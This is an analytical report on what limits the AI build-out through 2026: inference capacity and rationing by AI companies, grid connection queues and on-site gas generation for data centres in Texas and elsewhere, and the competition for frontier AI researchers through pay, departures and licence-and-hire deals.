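Demand is harder to measure. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers by the research firm Exponential View had both grown about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI also calculated demand if all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used as much as Meta's employees do, or as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

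These ranges overlap, so the world may not yet have been short of capacity at the end of 2025. A shortage was most likely for long requests, where the top of the demand range is eight times the supply. The growth rates matter more, because if demand grows tenfold each year and supply 3.4-fold, demand catches up within 18 months even when supply starts five times as large.

But the tenfold figure counts only tokens that companies served. They could not have served ten times as many with 3.4 times the capacity unless they had chips to spare or each token took less computing to produce. Smaller models and better software probably explain much of the difference. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know which models produced the tokens, and that falling prices created some of the demand. The comparison therefore shows that use is growing very fast, but not how many requests for the largest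 models go unmet.

### Capacity for agents

The long tasks that agents do put particular strain on memory. In November, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* how much of this work all the AI chips sold so far could do. By this estimate, capacity grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1.

Li measures capacity by the number of requests a chip can serve at once when each already has 262,000 tokens in memory and adds about 1,000 more. This measure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as calculation speed. By this measure, one GB300 chip can do as much as eight H200s, although it has only about twice as much HBM. Each gigabyte of HBM therefore supports roughly four times as much agent work in the newer chip, which is how capacity could grow so fast during a memory shortage.

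The result makes the May comparison look somewhat less alarming for agents, though 4.6 is still far below ten. The outlook for short requests may be worse than Epoch AI assumed, because total calculation speed grew only 2.6 times over the same year, not 3.4.

Capacity for agents will also probably grow more slowly. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Li expects Nvidia's next step, from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, to raise each chip's capacity about 2.2 times, compared with eight times for the step from the H200 to the GB300. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the output that Li's method predicts. Better software could recover some of the shortfall without new chips.

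### How companies ration computing power

When demand exceeds supply, an AI company can raise prices, limit use or give customers a cheaper model. In spring 2026 Anthropic mostly limited use. It made subscribers' allowances run out faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools, such as the agent OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Boris Cherny, who leads its programming tool Claude Code, also said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks.

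Flat-rate plans make such limits hard to avoid. A customer who uses an AI model ten times as much as another costs roughly ten times as much to serve, whereas heavier use of an email service costs the provider little extra. Lennart Heim expects companies to raise prices eventually, but said they preferred limits at the time because limits let everybody keep using the product.

When Anthropic restricted use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Heim attributed the difference to OpenAI having more computing power. Even so, OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while its programming assistant, Codex, was growing to 4 million weekly users. Anthropic also scheduled training around peak hours, so its shortage of computing power affected when it could do research as well as what it could sell.

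Epoch AI predicted in May that scarcity would make large models more expensive. But Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models in September, perhaps because they had become cheaper to run or because competitors were offering more. Prices per token are therefore a poor guide to how scarce chips are.

The prices that AI companies themselves pay for chips are better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic's short-term contracts are expensive, though scarcity explains only part of the higher price. Short contracts normally cost more because the supplier may soon have to find another customer. CoreWeave also reports good returns on Nvidia chips several generations old, which few customers would pay much for if newer chips were plentiful.

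## Why is electricity slow to arrive, and how do companies get round the wait?

Electricity is a small part of a data centre's budget, but the centre earns nothing until it has power, and getting that power can take longer than putting up the buildings.

Three separate shortages can delay electricity, though people often describe them as a single power shortage. They need different remedies, because building more power plants doesn't help a site that is waiting for a transformer. The first is a shortage of generation, where a region has too few power plants to cover its busiest hours. The second is a shortage of grid connections, where a region may have enough plants but lacks the wires, or the completed studies, to bring their power to a new site. The third is a shortage of equipment, where a developer may have permission to connect, or plans for its own power plant, but can't get turbines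 or transformers.

### How much power will frontier AI need?

OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on chips that drew 22 megawatts (MW). By 2025, the largest training runs each drew 100 to 150 MW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute. The report forecasts 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) per run by 2028. For 2030, Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 16 GW.

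The forecast starts from training compute, which has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The power needed grows more slowly because hardware does 33% to 52% more work per unit of energy each year, and training runs get 10% to 20% longer each year, which spreads the work over more days. With values near the middle of those ranges, power grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year. The observed growth from 2018 to 2025 was 2.2-fold a year. Over five years, growth of 2.2-fold a year multiplies power by about 50 and growth of 2.6-fold by about 120, which is why the range for 2030 is so wide.

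The forecast covers how much power developers would want if the trends continued. It does not model whether anyone could supply that much, and Epoch AI is doubtful about the upper end.

EPRI and Epoch AI also estimated in August 2025 that all AI data centres in the United States had about 5 GW of capacity, which could exceed 50 GW by 2030. The 5 GW figure already looks too low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world total at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, as the August forecast assumed, the country had about 15 GW. Capacity cannot have tripled in a few months, so most of the difference must come from the estimates rather than from growth.

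### How a large user joins the grid

Electricity flows along every available path, so a data centre cannot reserve a line between itself and one power plant. A large new user changes the flows on distant lines, and the grid operator has to check whether those lines can carry the new flows.

Texas is the best-documented case. Its main grid operator, ERCOT, provides about 90% of the state's electricity. The steps below follow *ERCOT Update*, a July 2026 presentation by ERCOT's chief executive (Vegas, 2026), and an essay by Ryan McEntush of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

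1. The developer applies, pays a study fee of $100,000 and puts down a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt. It also supplies a computer model of how the site's equipment will behave when the voltage changes.
2. Planners add the site to a simulation of the grid and break things. They might take out a transformer, then a power line or a generator as well, and see whether the rest of the grid can still carry the load.
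3. Where it cannot, they work out which lines and substations need upgrades, and what the developer has to pay.
4. ERCOT allocates the site a number of megawatts for each year from 2028 to 2032. A site may get part of its power early and the rest after the upgrades.
5. The utility builds the upgrades, and ERCOT gives final approval before the site switches on.

McEntush puts the whole process at 5 to 10 years for a large data centre.

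Data centres can also disrupt the grid by disconnecting suddenly, a problem planners rarely had with factories. Many switch to backup power at the first dip in voltage to protect their hardware, so one fault on a line can remove an enormous load within seconds and leave power plants producing more than anyone is using. Under some conditions, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can lose only about 3.2 GW of demand at once without trouble. A single 4 GW training site, the low end of the 2030 forecast, would exceed that limit if it disconnected all at once. Texas now requires new data centres to stay connected through routine faults.

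ERCOT used to study each connection request separately, under rules meant for 40 to 50 large users at a time. In 2025 it received 225 new requests by mid-November. The result of one study can also affect another, since two sites may need the same line. In June 2026 Texas regulators therefore approved a group study, Batch Zero, which covers all eligible users of 75 megawatts or more and divides the available capacity among them.

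### What do 474 gigawatts of requests show?

At the end of 2024, large users had asked ERCOT for 63 GW. By November 2025 the figure was 226 GW, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and by June 2026 it was 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. Texas has never used much more than 90 GW at any one time.

The queue grew so fast partly because a place in it is cheap. Suppose a developer wants one 1 GW campus and applies at five sites to see which can connect first. Its deposits come to $250 million. A project that falls two years behind can lose its capacity, but it forfeits only 20% of its deposit, plus whatever the utility has already spent. Letting four of the five lapse would therefore cost the developer about $40 million and those expenses. The campus costs around $38 billion, so this is a small price for connecting even a few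 weeks earlier. But planners can't tell the five requests apart, and the upgrades they design for the four sites the developer will drop affect the results for every other applicant.

The amounts shrink quickly at each later stage. The September figures below come from National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, and the March figures from lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tracker of ERCOT's published slides.

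| Large users in ERCOT's area | Gigawatts | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 474 | June |
| Provisionally in Batch Zero, still competing for capacity | 127.9 | September |
| Provisionally in Batch Zero's top tier, mostly with earlier studies complete | 66.4 | September |
| Approved to switch on | 9.0 | March |
| Of those, seen operating | 3.9 | March |

ERCOT left another 302 GW of projects out of Batch Zero. Most of them had no qualifying study by the 10 July deadline, and some had applied too late to get one, so their exclusion does not prove they were imaginary. Most of the requests were also less than a year old, and many data centres aim to open around 2030, so the 3.9 GW in operation does not mean that Texas turns away 99% of applicants.

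So the 474 GW is a count of applications and a poor forecast of demand. *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT has disavowed the demand forecasts its rules produce from such requests. But the 66.4 GW in the top tier is nearly three times the 23 GW of generating capacity that Texas added in 2024 and 2025 together. Even if developers build only half that tier, the grid will have to grow much faster than it has.

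### The queue for power plants

New power plants need a grid connection too, and wait in a separate queue. The American Public Power Association summarises Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 findings on this queue. At the end of 2025, plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting across the United States. The typical project took well over three years from request to connection agreement, and more than five years to start operating. In 2005 the median wait was less than 20 months, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

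Most of the plants in the queue will never be built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. Even after signing a connection agreement, more than 40% drop out. If 13% of the present queue were built, it would supply about 270 GW, several times what AI is likely to need. But more than a third of the queue is batteries, which store power and don't generate it, and another large part is solar.

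There are some signs of improvement. The queue shrank by 10% in 2025, when developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests. Texas, California and two other regions signed record amounts of connection agreements. Gas capacity in the queue rose by 86% to 253 GW, which moves part of the bottleneck to turbine manufacturing.

### Turbines and transformers

Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, counts 110 GW of gas turbine orders worldwide against 60 to 70 GW of manufacturing capacity, National Law Review reports. The 110 GW probably leaves out many older orders, because one manufacturer, GE Vernova, had 83 GW under contract at the end of 2025. GE Vernova is on pace to make 20 GW a year, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive gas demand*, so those contracts would take about four years to fill. It aims for 24 GW a year in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Mitsubishi Power has sold everything it can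 make through 2028.

Average delivery times for gas turbines in the United States have reached six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Some blades for the hottest part of a turbine take 60 to 90 weeks to make, so Musk's companies have started making their own.

Turbine prices have nearly tripled since 2019 and may reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. This hardly matters to an AI company, because at that price the turbines for a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $600 million, less than 2% of the price of the data centre.

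Every large site, even one that generates its own power, also needs transformers, which lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level the buildings can use. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that transformers, turbines, generators and substations can each take years to arrive because manufacturers face tariffs, higher prices and limited capacity, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic, 3,4 miliardi per 1,7 GW di generatori a gas* (2026). A shortage of electricians can then delay installation.

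### Generating power on site

The fastest way round the grid is to burn gas next to the data centre, as xAI did at Colossus. xAI's newer site in Mississippi has eight converted jet engines that can together generate up to 400 megawatts. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, has bought 29 GE Vernova turbines with a combined capacity of 986 megawatts. McEntush writes that the campus OpenAI uses there runs on grid power and keeps gas as a backup. A 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft next door will have its own power plant.

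Anthropic made the largest known purchase of this kind by a frontier AI company. In late September 2026 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators and the engineering work to install them, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not immediately verify (CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*). A Texas supplier, OnePWR Solutions, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but then needed more money to complete the purchase. Anthropic took over the orders and OnePWR's place in Caterpillar's production schedule.

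Industry insiders told the energy writer Robert Bryce, in *Anthropic Goes Otto*, that these machines are piston engines, which work much like a car engine, though many reports called them turbines. Engines are smaller than the big turbines, so a site needs more of them, but AI companies buy them because a turbine can take four years or more to arrive. Anthropic has also ordered 470 MW of generators from the Houston company ERock, according to EnergyCapital's *ERock scores Anthropic deal, sees order backlog soar to $1.7B*. Together the two orders equal nearly a third of the roughly 7 GW that Anthropic aims to have in 2027, though neither company has said when all the machines will run.

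Buyers now have to wait for engines as well. ERock has committed its production into early 2028. It will start installing generators for a 486-megawatt order near Midland, Texas, in mid-2027 and finish a year later. That is still years faster than waiting for a new turbine or a full grid connection.

Anthropic's price works out at $2 billion per gigawatt, about 5% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. That excludes fuel and maintenance, and on-site power almost always costs more than grid power. If it cost twice as much, powering a one-gigawatt site would cost about $0.6 billion more a year. A fully equipped site with no electricity loses more than $7 billion a year in capital costs, so a one-year wait would cost as much as about 12 years of that extra cost.

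Even so, the companies behind every on-site project McEntush knows of intend to join the grid when they can. They then keep the engines as a backup, or use them to sell power to the grid when supplies are tight.

The main drawback is pollution and the legal trouble it brings. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, is challenging the emissions permits for xAI's turbines in Mississippi. Companies that avoid the wait for electricity may also have to wait for gas. Anthropic expects more competition for natural gas and pipeline space.

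### Using the existing grid differently

Some developers build beside a power plant that already has a grid connection. Amazon bought a campus next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power lines between states, rejected a plan to send it more power directly from the plant. Utilities had argued that the campus would avoid grid charges and leave other customers to pay them. Amazon now pays for delivery as other customers do, so the location saves it little money.

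In Texas, the data centre company CyrusOne got permission in May 2026 for a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant. Such a site takes power from everyone who used the plant before, so regulators required the campus to cut its use, or switch to backup power, within 30 minutes whenever the grid operator, ERCOT, asks.

A data centre without a power plant next door can also connect sooner by promising to cut its use at peak times. Grids are built to meet demand in a few extreme hours a year and have spare capacity for most of the rest. Demand in ERCOT's area ranged from 47 GW to 83 GW in June 2026 (ERCOT, 2026). A data centre can't use some of that gap, since solar plants produce nothing at night, but a site that stays off the grid in the tightest hours needs far fewer new plants and lines. In June 2026, FERC also approved a plan for conditional connections by the Southwest Power Pool, which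 runs the grid in much of the central United States (Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026)).

The cost depends on how many hours the chips stand idle. A one-gigawatt site with yearly costs of $8.5 billion would waste about $97 million if it stopped completely for 100 hours a year, and less if it had backup generators. Training can pause and resume later, but customers using a model on a hot afternoon want answers at once, so a site that mostly serves customers would need backup generators.

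Former cryptocurrency mines already have grid connections. TeraWulf's site at Lake Mariner is one example, and the bitcoin miner Hut 8 is involved in a 350-megawatt project in Texas where Anthropic will rent chips from Lambda (Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $35 Billion Lambda Cloud Deal*). The old buildings are rarely suitable for AI chips, and the loan for TeraWulf's new ones comes to about $8.5 billion per gigawatt. Both sites are well below a gigawatt, so they suit inference and experiments better than the largest training runs.

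### Spreading one training run over several sites

A company that cannot get 4 GW in one place may be able to get 1 GW at each of four sites. During training, the chips must repeatedly combine their adjustments to the model's weights, so the sites need very fast links, or chips may sit idle waiting for data. Companies have used such links to synchronise data centres 15 to 50 miles apart, EPRI writes, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. In November 2025 Microsoft described a new site in Atlanta and another in Wisconsin, many hundreds of miles away, as parts of one supercomputer (Fortune (2025)).

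Spreading the work across sites lets a company use whichever connections are ready first, and it lowers the risk that one fault removes several gigawatts from one grid. It doesn't reduce the total power needed, and it adds the cost of the links between sites. If it works well over long distances, the power available at the best single site will no longer limit the size of a training run.

### The Texas freeze and local opposition

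Texas had been one of the easiest places to build data centres. On 3 August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of those trying to connect to the grid. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large connection requests. It also stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more permission to switch on, including 17 that had completed every other step.

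Sites with their own power plants escaped that pause. But on 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres, and an on-site gas plant needs an air permit (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). Chevron, which plans a gas plant for a Microsoft campus in West Texas, said the freeze could delay its final decision into 2027.

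The regulator began issuing permits again in mid-November. One of the first went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre in the south of the state, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid connections was apparently still in force on 28 November. ERCOT is due to report on its audit on 10 December, and the state's utility commission will discuss it a week later.

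Texas may not issue permits for long, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centres after she takes office in January. Republicans and Democrats across the state had fought projects all year over noise, water, pollution and the reliability of the grid (La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). Secrecy made the opposition stronger. Officials in Hood County had to consider a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing which company was behind it, and by June only 28 of 377 companies had answered a state survey about their use of resources. After Abbott ordered the audit, ERCOT got answers for 93% of projects.

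### The federal orders of June 2026

On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for connecting large users or propose better ones. They had 60 days to answer its questions and 30 days to report on how they would ensure enough generation (National Law Review's *FERC Issues Show Cause Order on Large Load Interconnection Reforms* (2026)). ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, is not one of the six because that grid is largely separate from its neighbours.

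FERC said the existing rules appeared unjust and unreasonable, but each region will have to write its own reforms and get them approved, because FERC did not impose the single national rule that the Trump administration had suggested (Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*). This is slower, though the regions differ enough that one rule might have suited few of them. The orders themselves changed nothing for developers already in the queue.

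### Who pays for the grid?

A new data centre may need its own short line and substation, and it may also force the utility to strengthen lines that everybody uses. Charging the developer for its own substation is simple. In Texas, a contract that the utility commission's staff proposed in November would make large users pay the full cost of such facilities. It is harder to decide who should pay for the shared lines, because they may also help existing customers. If the data centre never opens, those customers have to pay for lines they did not need.

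Texas has divided the cost of shared lines according to how much each large customer uses during the grid's summer peaks. A 1 GW campus on a 90 GW grid would pay about 1.1% of the total. If it cut its use to 0.1 GW in those few hours, it would pay 0.1%, although the lines would still have to carry its full load for most of the year. In July regulators proposed to count all 12 monthly peaks and charge large users as if they always ran at full capacity. This would protect households better, but data centres would lose much of the saving they get from cutting use when the grid is under strain.

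Georgia's public service commission has allowed the utility Georgia Power to add almost 10 GW of generation by 2030, about 80% of it for data centres. Three years earlier, the company had forecast a need for 0.4 GW. A rule from January 2025 makes large users pay for the lines that serve them. In 2026 the commission began investigating whether the rule works, and it expects to finish by the end of the year.

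It is hard to say how much AI has already added to household bills. In one typical part of Texas, regulated charges such as those for power lines rose from 28% of the average home's bill in 2002 to 40% in 2025, but most of that period came before the AI boom.

In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, including the share other customers would normally pay. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* also commits the company to help bring new power plants online and to cut its electricity use at peak times. The promise leaves a large gap because Anthropic rents most of its compute and, as IBTimes UK points out, has not settled what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

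### Will power stop the build-out by 2030?

The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have all named electricity as a limit on AI. Epoch AI once thought companies could probably get the chips and money for AI supercomputers but might run short of power by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By December 2025 it was less worried, and four of its researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people believed.

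Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity and that the obstacle is the process of connecting to the grid. Grid operators mostly serve applicants in order of arrival, so a valuable project can wait behind one that will never be built. They also give little credit to sites that offer to supply their own power for a few hours. Better rules could fix both problems without new power plants.

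The evidence supports much of this. Demand in Texas is far below its peak most of the time, and developers across the country have proposed far more plants than AI needs. But rules are only part of the problem. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand. ERCOT expects to run short in the summer of 2028, though inflated requests distort its forecasts as well as its queue. Reforming the queue also will not make turbine blades or transformers faster to manufacture.

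On-site power matters more for the next few years, because it doesn't have to wait for reform. Researchers at the firm SemiAnalysis expect the grid to fall behind and more than half of the data centres built each year to rely on on-site power by 2028 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, *US Grid Constraints*, 2026). The firm is already tracking orders for 75 GW of on-site generating equipment, McEntush writes. Some of those orders are probably as speculative as the requests in ERCOT's queue, but even if only half of the equipment arrived, it could supply more power than all the world's AI data centres used at the end of 2025.

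Power is therefore unlikely to stop the build-out by 2030, but it will delay many sites, raise their electricity costs and push companies towards several medium-sized campuses instead of one huge one. Politics is a more serious threat than engineering, since AI companies can afford almost any price for electricity but still need permits for power plants.

China has built power plants much faster than the United States. It connected 429 GW in 2024, ten times as much, according to figures from the analyst Caroline Wang reported in the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of this and on average produce much less than their full capacity, so the difference in usable electricity is smaller. But China's new coal and gas plants alone came to 54 GW, more than everything the United States added that year. Chinese AI companies are therefore less likely to wait for power, though American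 export controls make it harder for them to get chips.

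## Are there enough people to build frontier AI?

Few researchers can train a frontier model. Those who can are very well paid, and AI companies hire many of them from each other. There are millions of electricians, pipefitters and other construction workers, but a data centre may need thousands of them in a place where few live.

### How many people work at the leading companies?

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its workforce therefore grew about 2.7-fold a year. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*.

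Many of the new employees sell AI rather than build it. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Total headcount is therefore a poor guide to the number of researchers. Comparisons with Google are even harder because, as Epoch AI's *AI companies* points out, many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for Google DeepMind.

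### What do they earn?

Anthropic spent $1.71 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. That is about $322,000 per employee for the quarter. Shares and share options made up about $1.1 billion of the total, leaving roughly $115,000 per employee for cash pay, benefits and payroll taxes, or $460,000 a year.

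Early employees gained far more from the rising share price. At the end of June, Anthropic's staff held options to buy shares at an average of $2.89, and the company went public at $83. The data firm Hill.com estimates that about 2,800 employees held shares worth more than $10 million at that price, and about 600 held more than $100 million, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*.

OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) puts the average salary at about £794,000 and attributes most of the rest of the £2.3m to share awards. Some of these employees work in sales, so the high pay is not limited to researchers.

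The largest known offers came from Meta in 2025, when it was trying to catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. He was describing a competitor's offers, but Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* also reports nine-figure deals. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* reports that OpenAI later announced bonuses of $1.5 million to keep people.

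Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic employees, arguing that someone Mark Zuckerberg happens to pick should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Very large offers have spread beyond the frontier companies. Renbarger and Weber (2026) heard that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had won over one intern with a $20 million package (*AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*).

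Such sums can make sense because a few people decide how to use an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's compute bill is running at almost $40 billion a year, so a researcher whose ideas made that compute 0.25% more productive would be worth about $100 million a year to the company. Predicting who will have such ideas is much harder than estimating their value.

### Why is the experience so hard to get?

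A student can learn the mathematics of AI from published papers and practise on small models, but some problems appear only in very large training runs. Training Grok 4 cost roughly $490 million, and no university could spend that much to give its students practice.

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gives a rare account of how often large training runs fail. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Engineers therefore write software that detects a fault, isolates the broken machine and restarts training from a recently saved copy of the model.

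Other failures are harder to recognise. The model's error rate may suddenly rise because of bad data, a faulty chip or a poor choice of settings, and someone has to decide whether to continue, go back to an earlier point in the run or change something. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $200,000 an hour while the team decides. Researchers also have to judge which results from small experiments will hold in the full run, since they can rarely afford to repeat it.

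AI companies keep much of this knowledge secret, so people mostly learn it by working at one, and they take it with them when they leave. Only 14 people wrote Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama model, and by the summer of 2025 just three of them still worked at the company.

### Why does compute attract researchers?

Besides money, researchers who change jobs often want access to compute, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue their own ideas, according to Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios. Researchers need compute to test whether a promising method works.

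Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Shortly before, Google had moved compute from one of his projects to a team in London, according to sources in *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* (Love, Mascarenhas and Metz). Disputes over compute had led other employees to leave Google too. Google has as much compute as almost anyone, so having a lot of it does not help a company keep researchers who cannot get enough for their own work.

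Compute was probably not the only reason for these departures. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time, and new employees could expect a large gain if they joined first. (OpenAI has since postponed its offering.)

### Who has been moving?

Anthropic was already attracting people from its competitors in 2025. The investment firm SignalFire found that 80% of the staff Anthropic had hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Part of that imbalance is normal for a young company that is hiring fast.

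In June 2026 Anthropic hired John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He had spent almost nine years at Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses another top AI researcher*. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on Google's Gemini models, planned to follow him. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that Google still won its "fair share" of the best people and had the largest research staff of any lab.

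Start-ups have struggled more to keep their staff. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 20 former colleagues and raised $2 billion. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, soon went to Meta. Two others, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and a fourth, Lilian Weng, had left by August.

Even if a start-up's investors refuse to sell the company, they cannot stop its founders from leaving. Meta reportedly tried to buy Thinking Machines before hiring Tulloch. It also failed to buy Safe Superintelligence and then hired its co-founder Daniel Gross, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*.

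### Hiring a team without buying the company

A large company can also hire most of a start-up's best people at once. It offers jobs to the founders and key researchers and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The start-up uses that money to pay its investors, who might otherwise try to block the departures. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using the technology and continue with its remaining staff.

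This is faster than an ordinary takeover, which may have to wait for competition regulators, and the buyer does not have to take on every employee, contract and lawsuit. But regulators can still investigate. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it.

The terms in the table come mainly from the companies' announcements and press reports at the time.

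| Deal | Payment | Who moved | What happened to the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million, mostly for a licence | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | It turned to selling AI to businesses |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | A licence deal that valued the company at $2.5 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 other staff | It kept running its chatbots |
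| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% of the shares, without votes | Alexandr Wang and a few colleagues | It stayed in business but lost work from Meta's competitors |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion for a licence and the hires | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 other staff | Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest within days |

If the licences in their deals were worth nothing, Google paid about $60 million for each person it hired from Windsurf, and Microsoft paid about $10 million per person. Meta, by contrast, paid $14.3 billion for a large stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data and had its own customers. Most of that money therefore cannot count as the price of hiring Wang, who went on to lead Meta's AI work.

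Some deals bring in a start-up's staff without a licence to its technology. In 2025 Anthropic hired the three founders of HumanLoop, a London start-up, and most of its engineers and researchers without buying the company or its intellectual property, according to City AM's *Anthropic*.

### Do such deals create more talent?

At first, alliances with large technology firms only move talent between employers. Suppose 100 people can run a large training run. If 20 of them change employers, there are still 100. The total grows only when experienced people teach others. If everyone with the skill, including those newly trained, taught one newcomer a year, the 100 would become 200 after one year and 800 after three.

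More people can learn to build frontier AI when staff move from a start-up with too few chips to a company where they can work on large models and train colleagues. High pay can also draw physicists, mathematicians and programmers into AI. The chance of a large payout encourages people to found start-ups, where others can gain some experience.

But frequent moves also disrupt the teams that people leave, and companies pay repeatedly for the same few researchers. Shazeer left Google to found Character.AI, returned three years later through Google's deal with the company, and went to OpenAI less than two years after that. Google probably got much useful work from him, since he helped lead Gemini, but his moves didn't increase the number of researchers with his skills.

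### Universities and visas

Universities still teach most future researchers the basics, but a doctorate takes about five years, so enrolling more students today would not relieve a shortage soon. AI companies are also hiring professors. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim describes economists and philosophers who left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns almost three times the typical pay of an American professor in these fields. Academics who move can also closely examine systems that outsiders can hardly study. If the same happens in computer science, companies will gain researchers now, but universities will have fewer people to train the next ones.

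Immigration matters because much of the American AI workforce comes from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States.

Many foreign engineers work in the United States on H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for many new H-1B workers, mainly those still abroad. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the fee in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). Trump extended the order that September until September 2027, but a second court, in California, blocked it on 30 September.

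Employers therefore did not have to pay the $100,000 fee in early October 2026, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. The government has appealed the June ruling and intends to collect the fee if it wins. It has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which had not taken effect by early October. The proposed fee would apply to the roughly 85,000 H-1B visas available each year under the legal cap, and would also cover foreign students already in the country, who were exempt from the 2025 fee.

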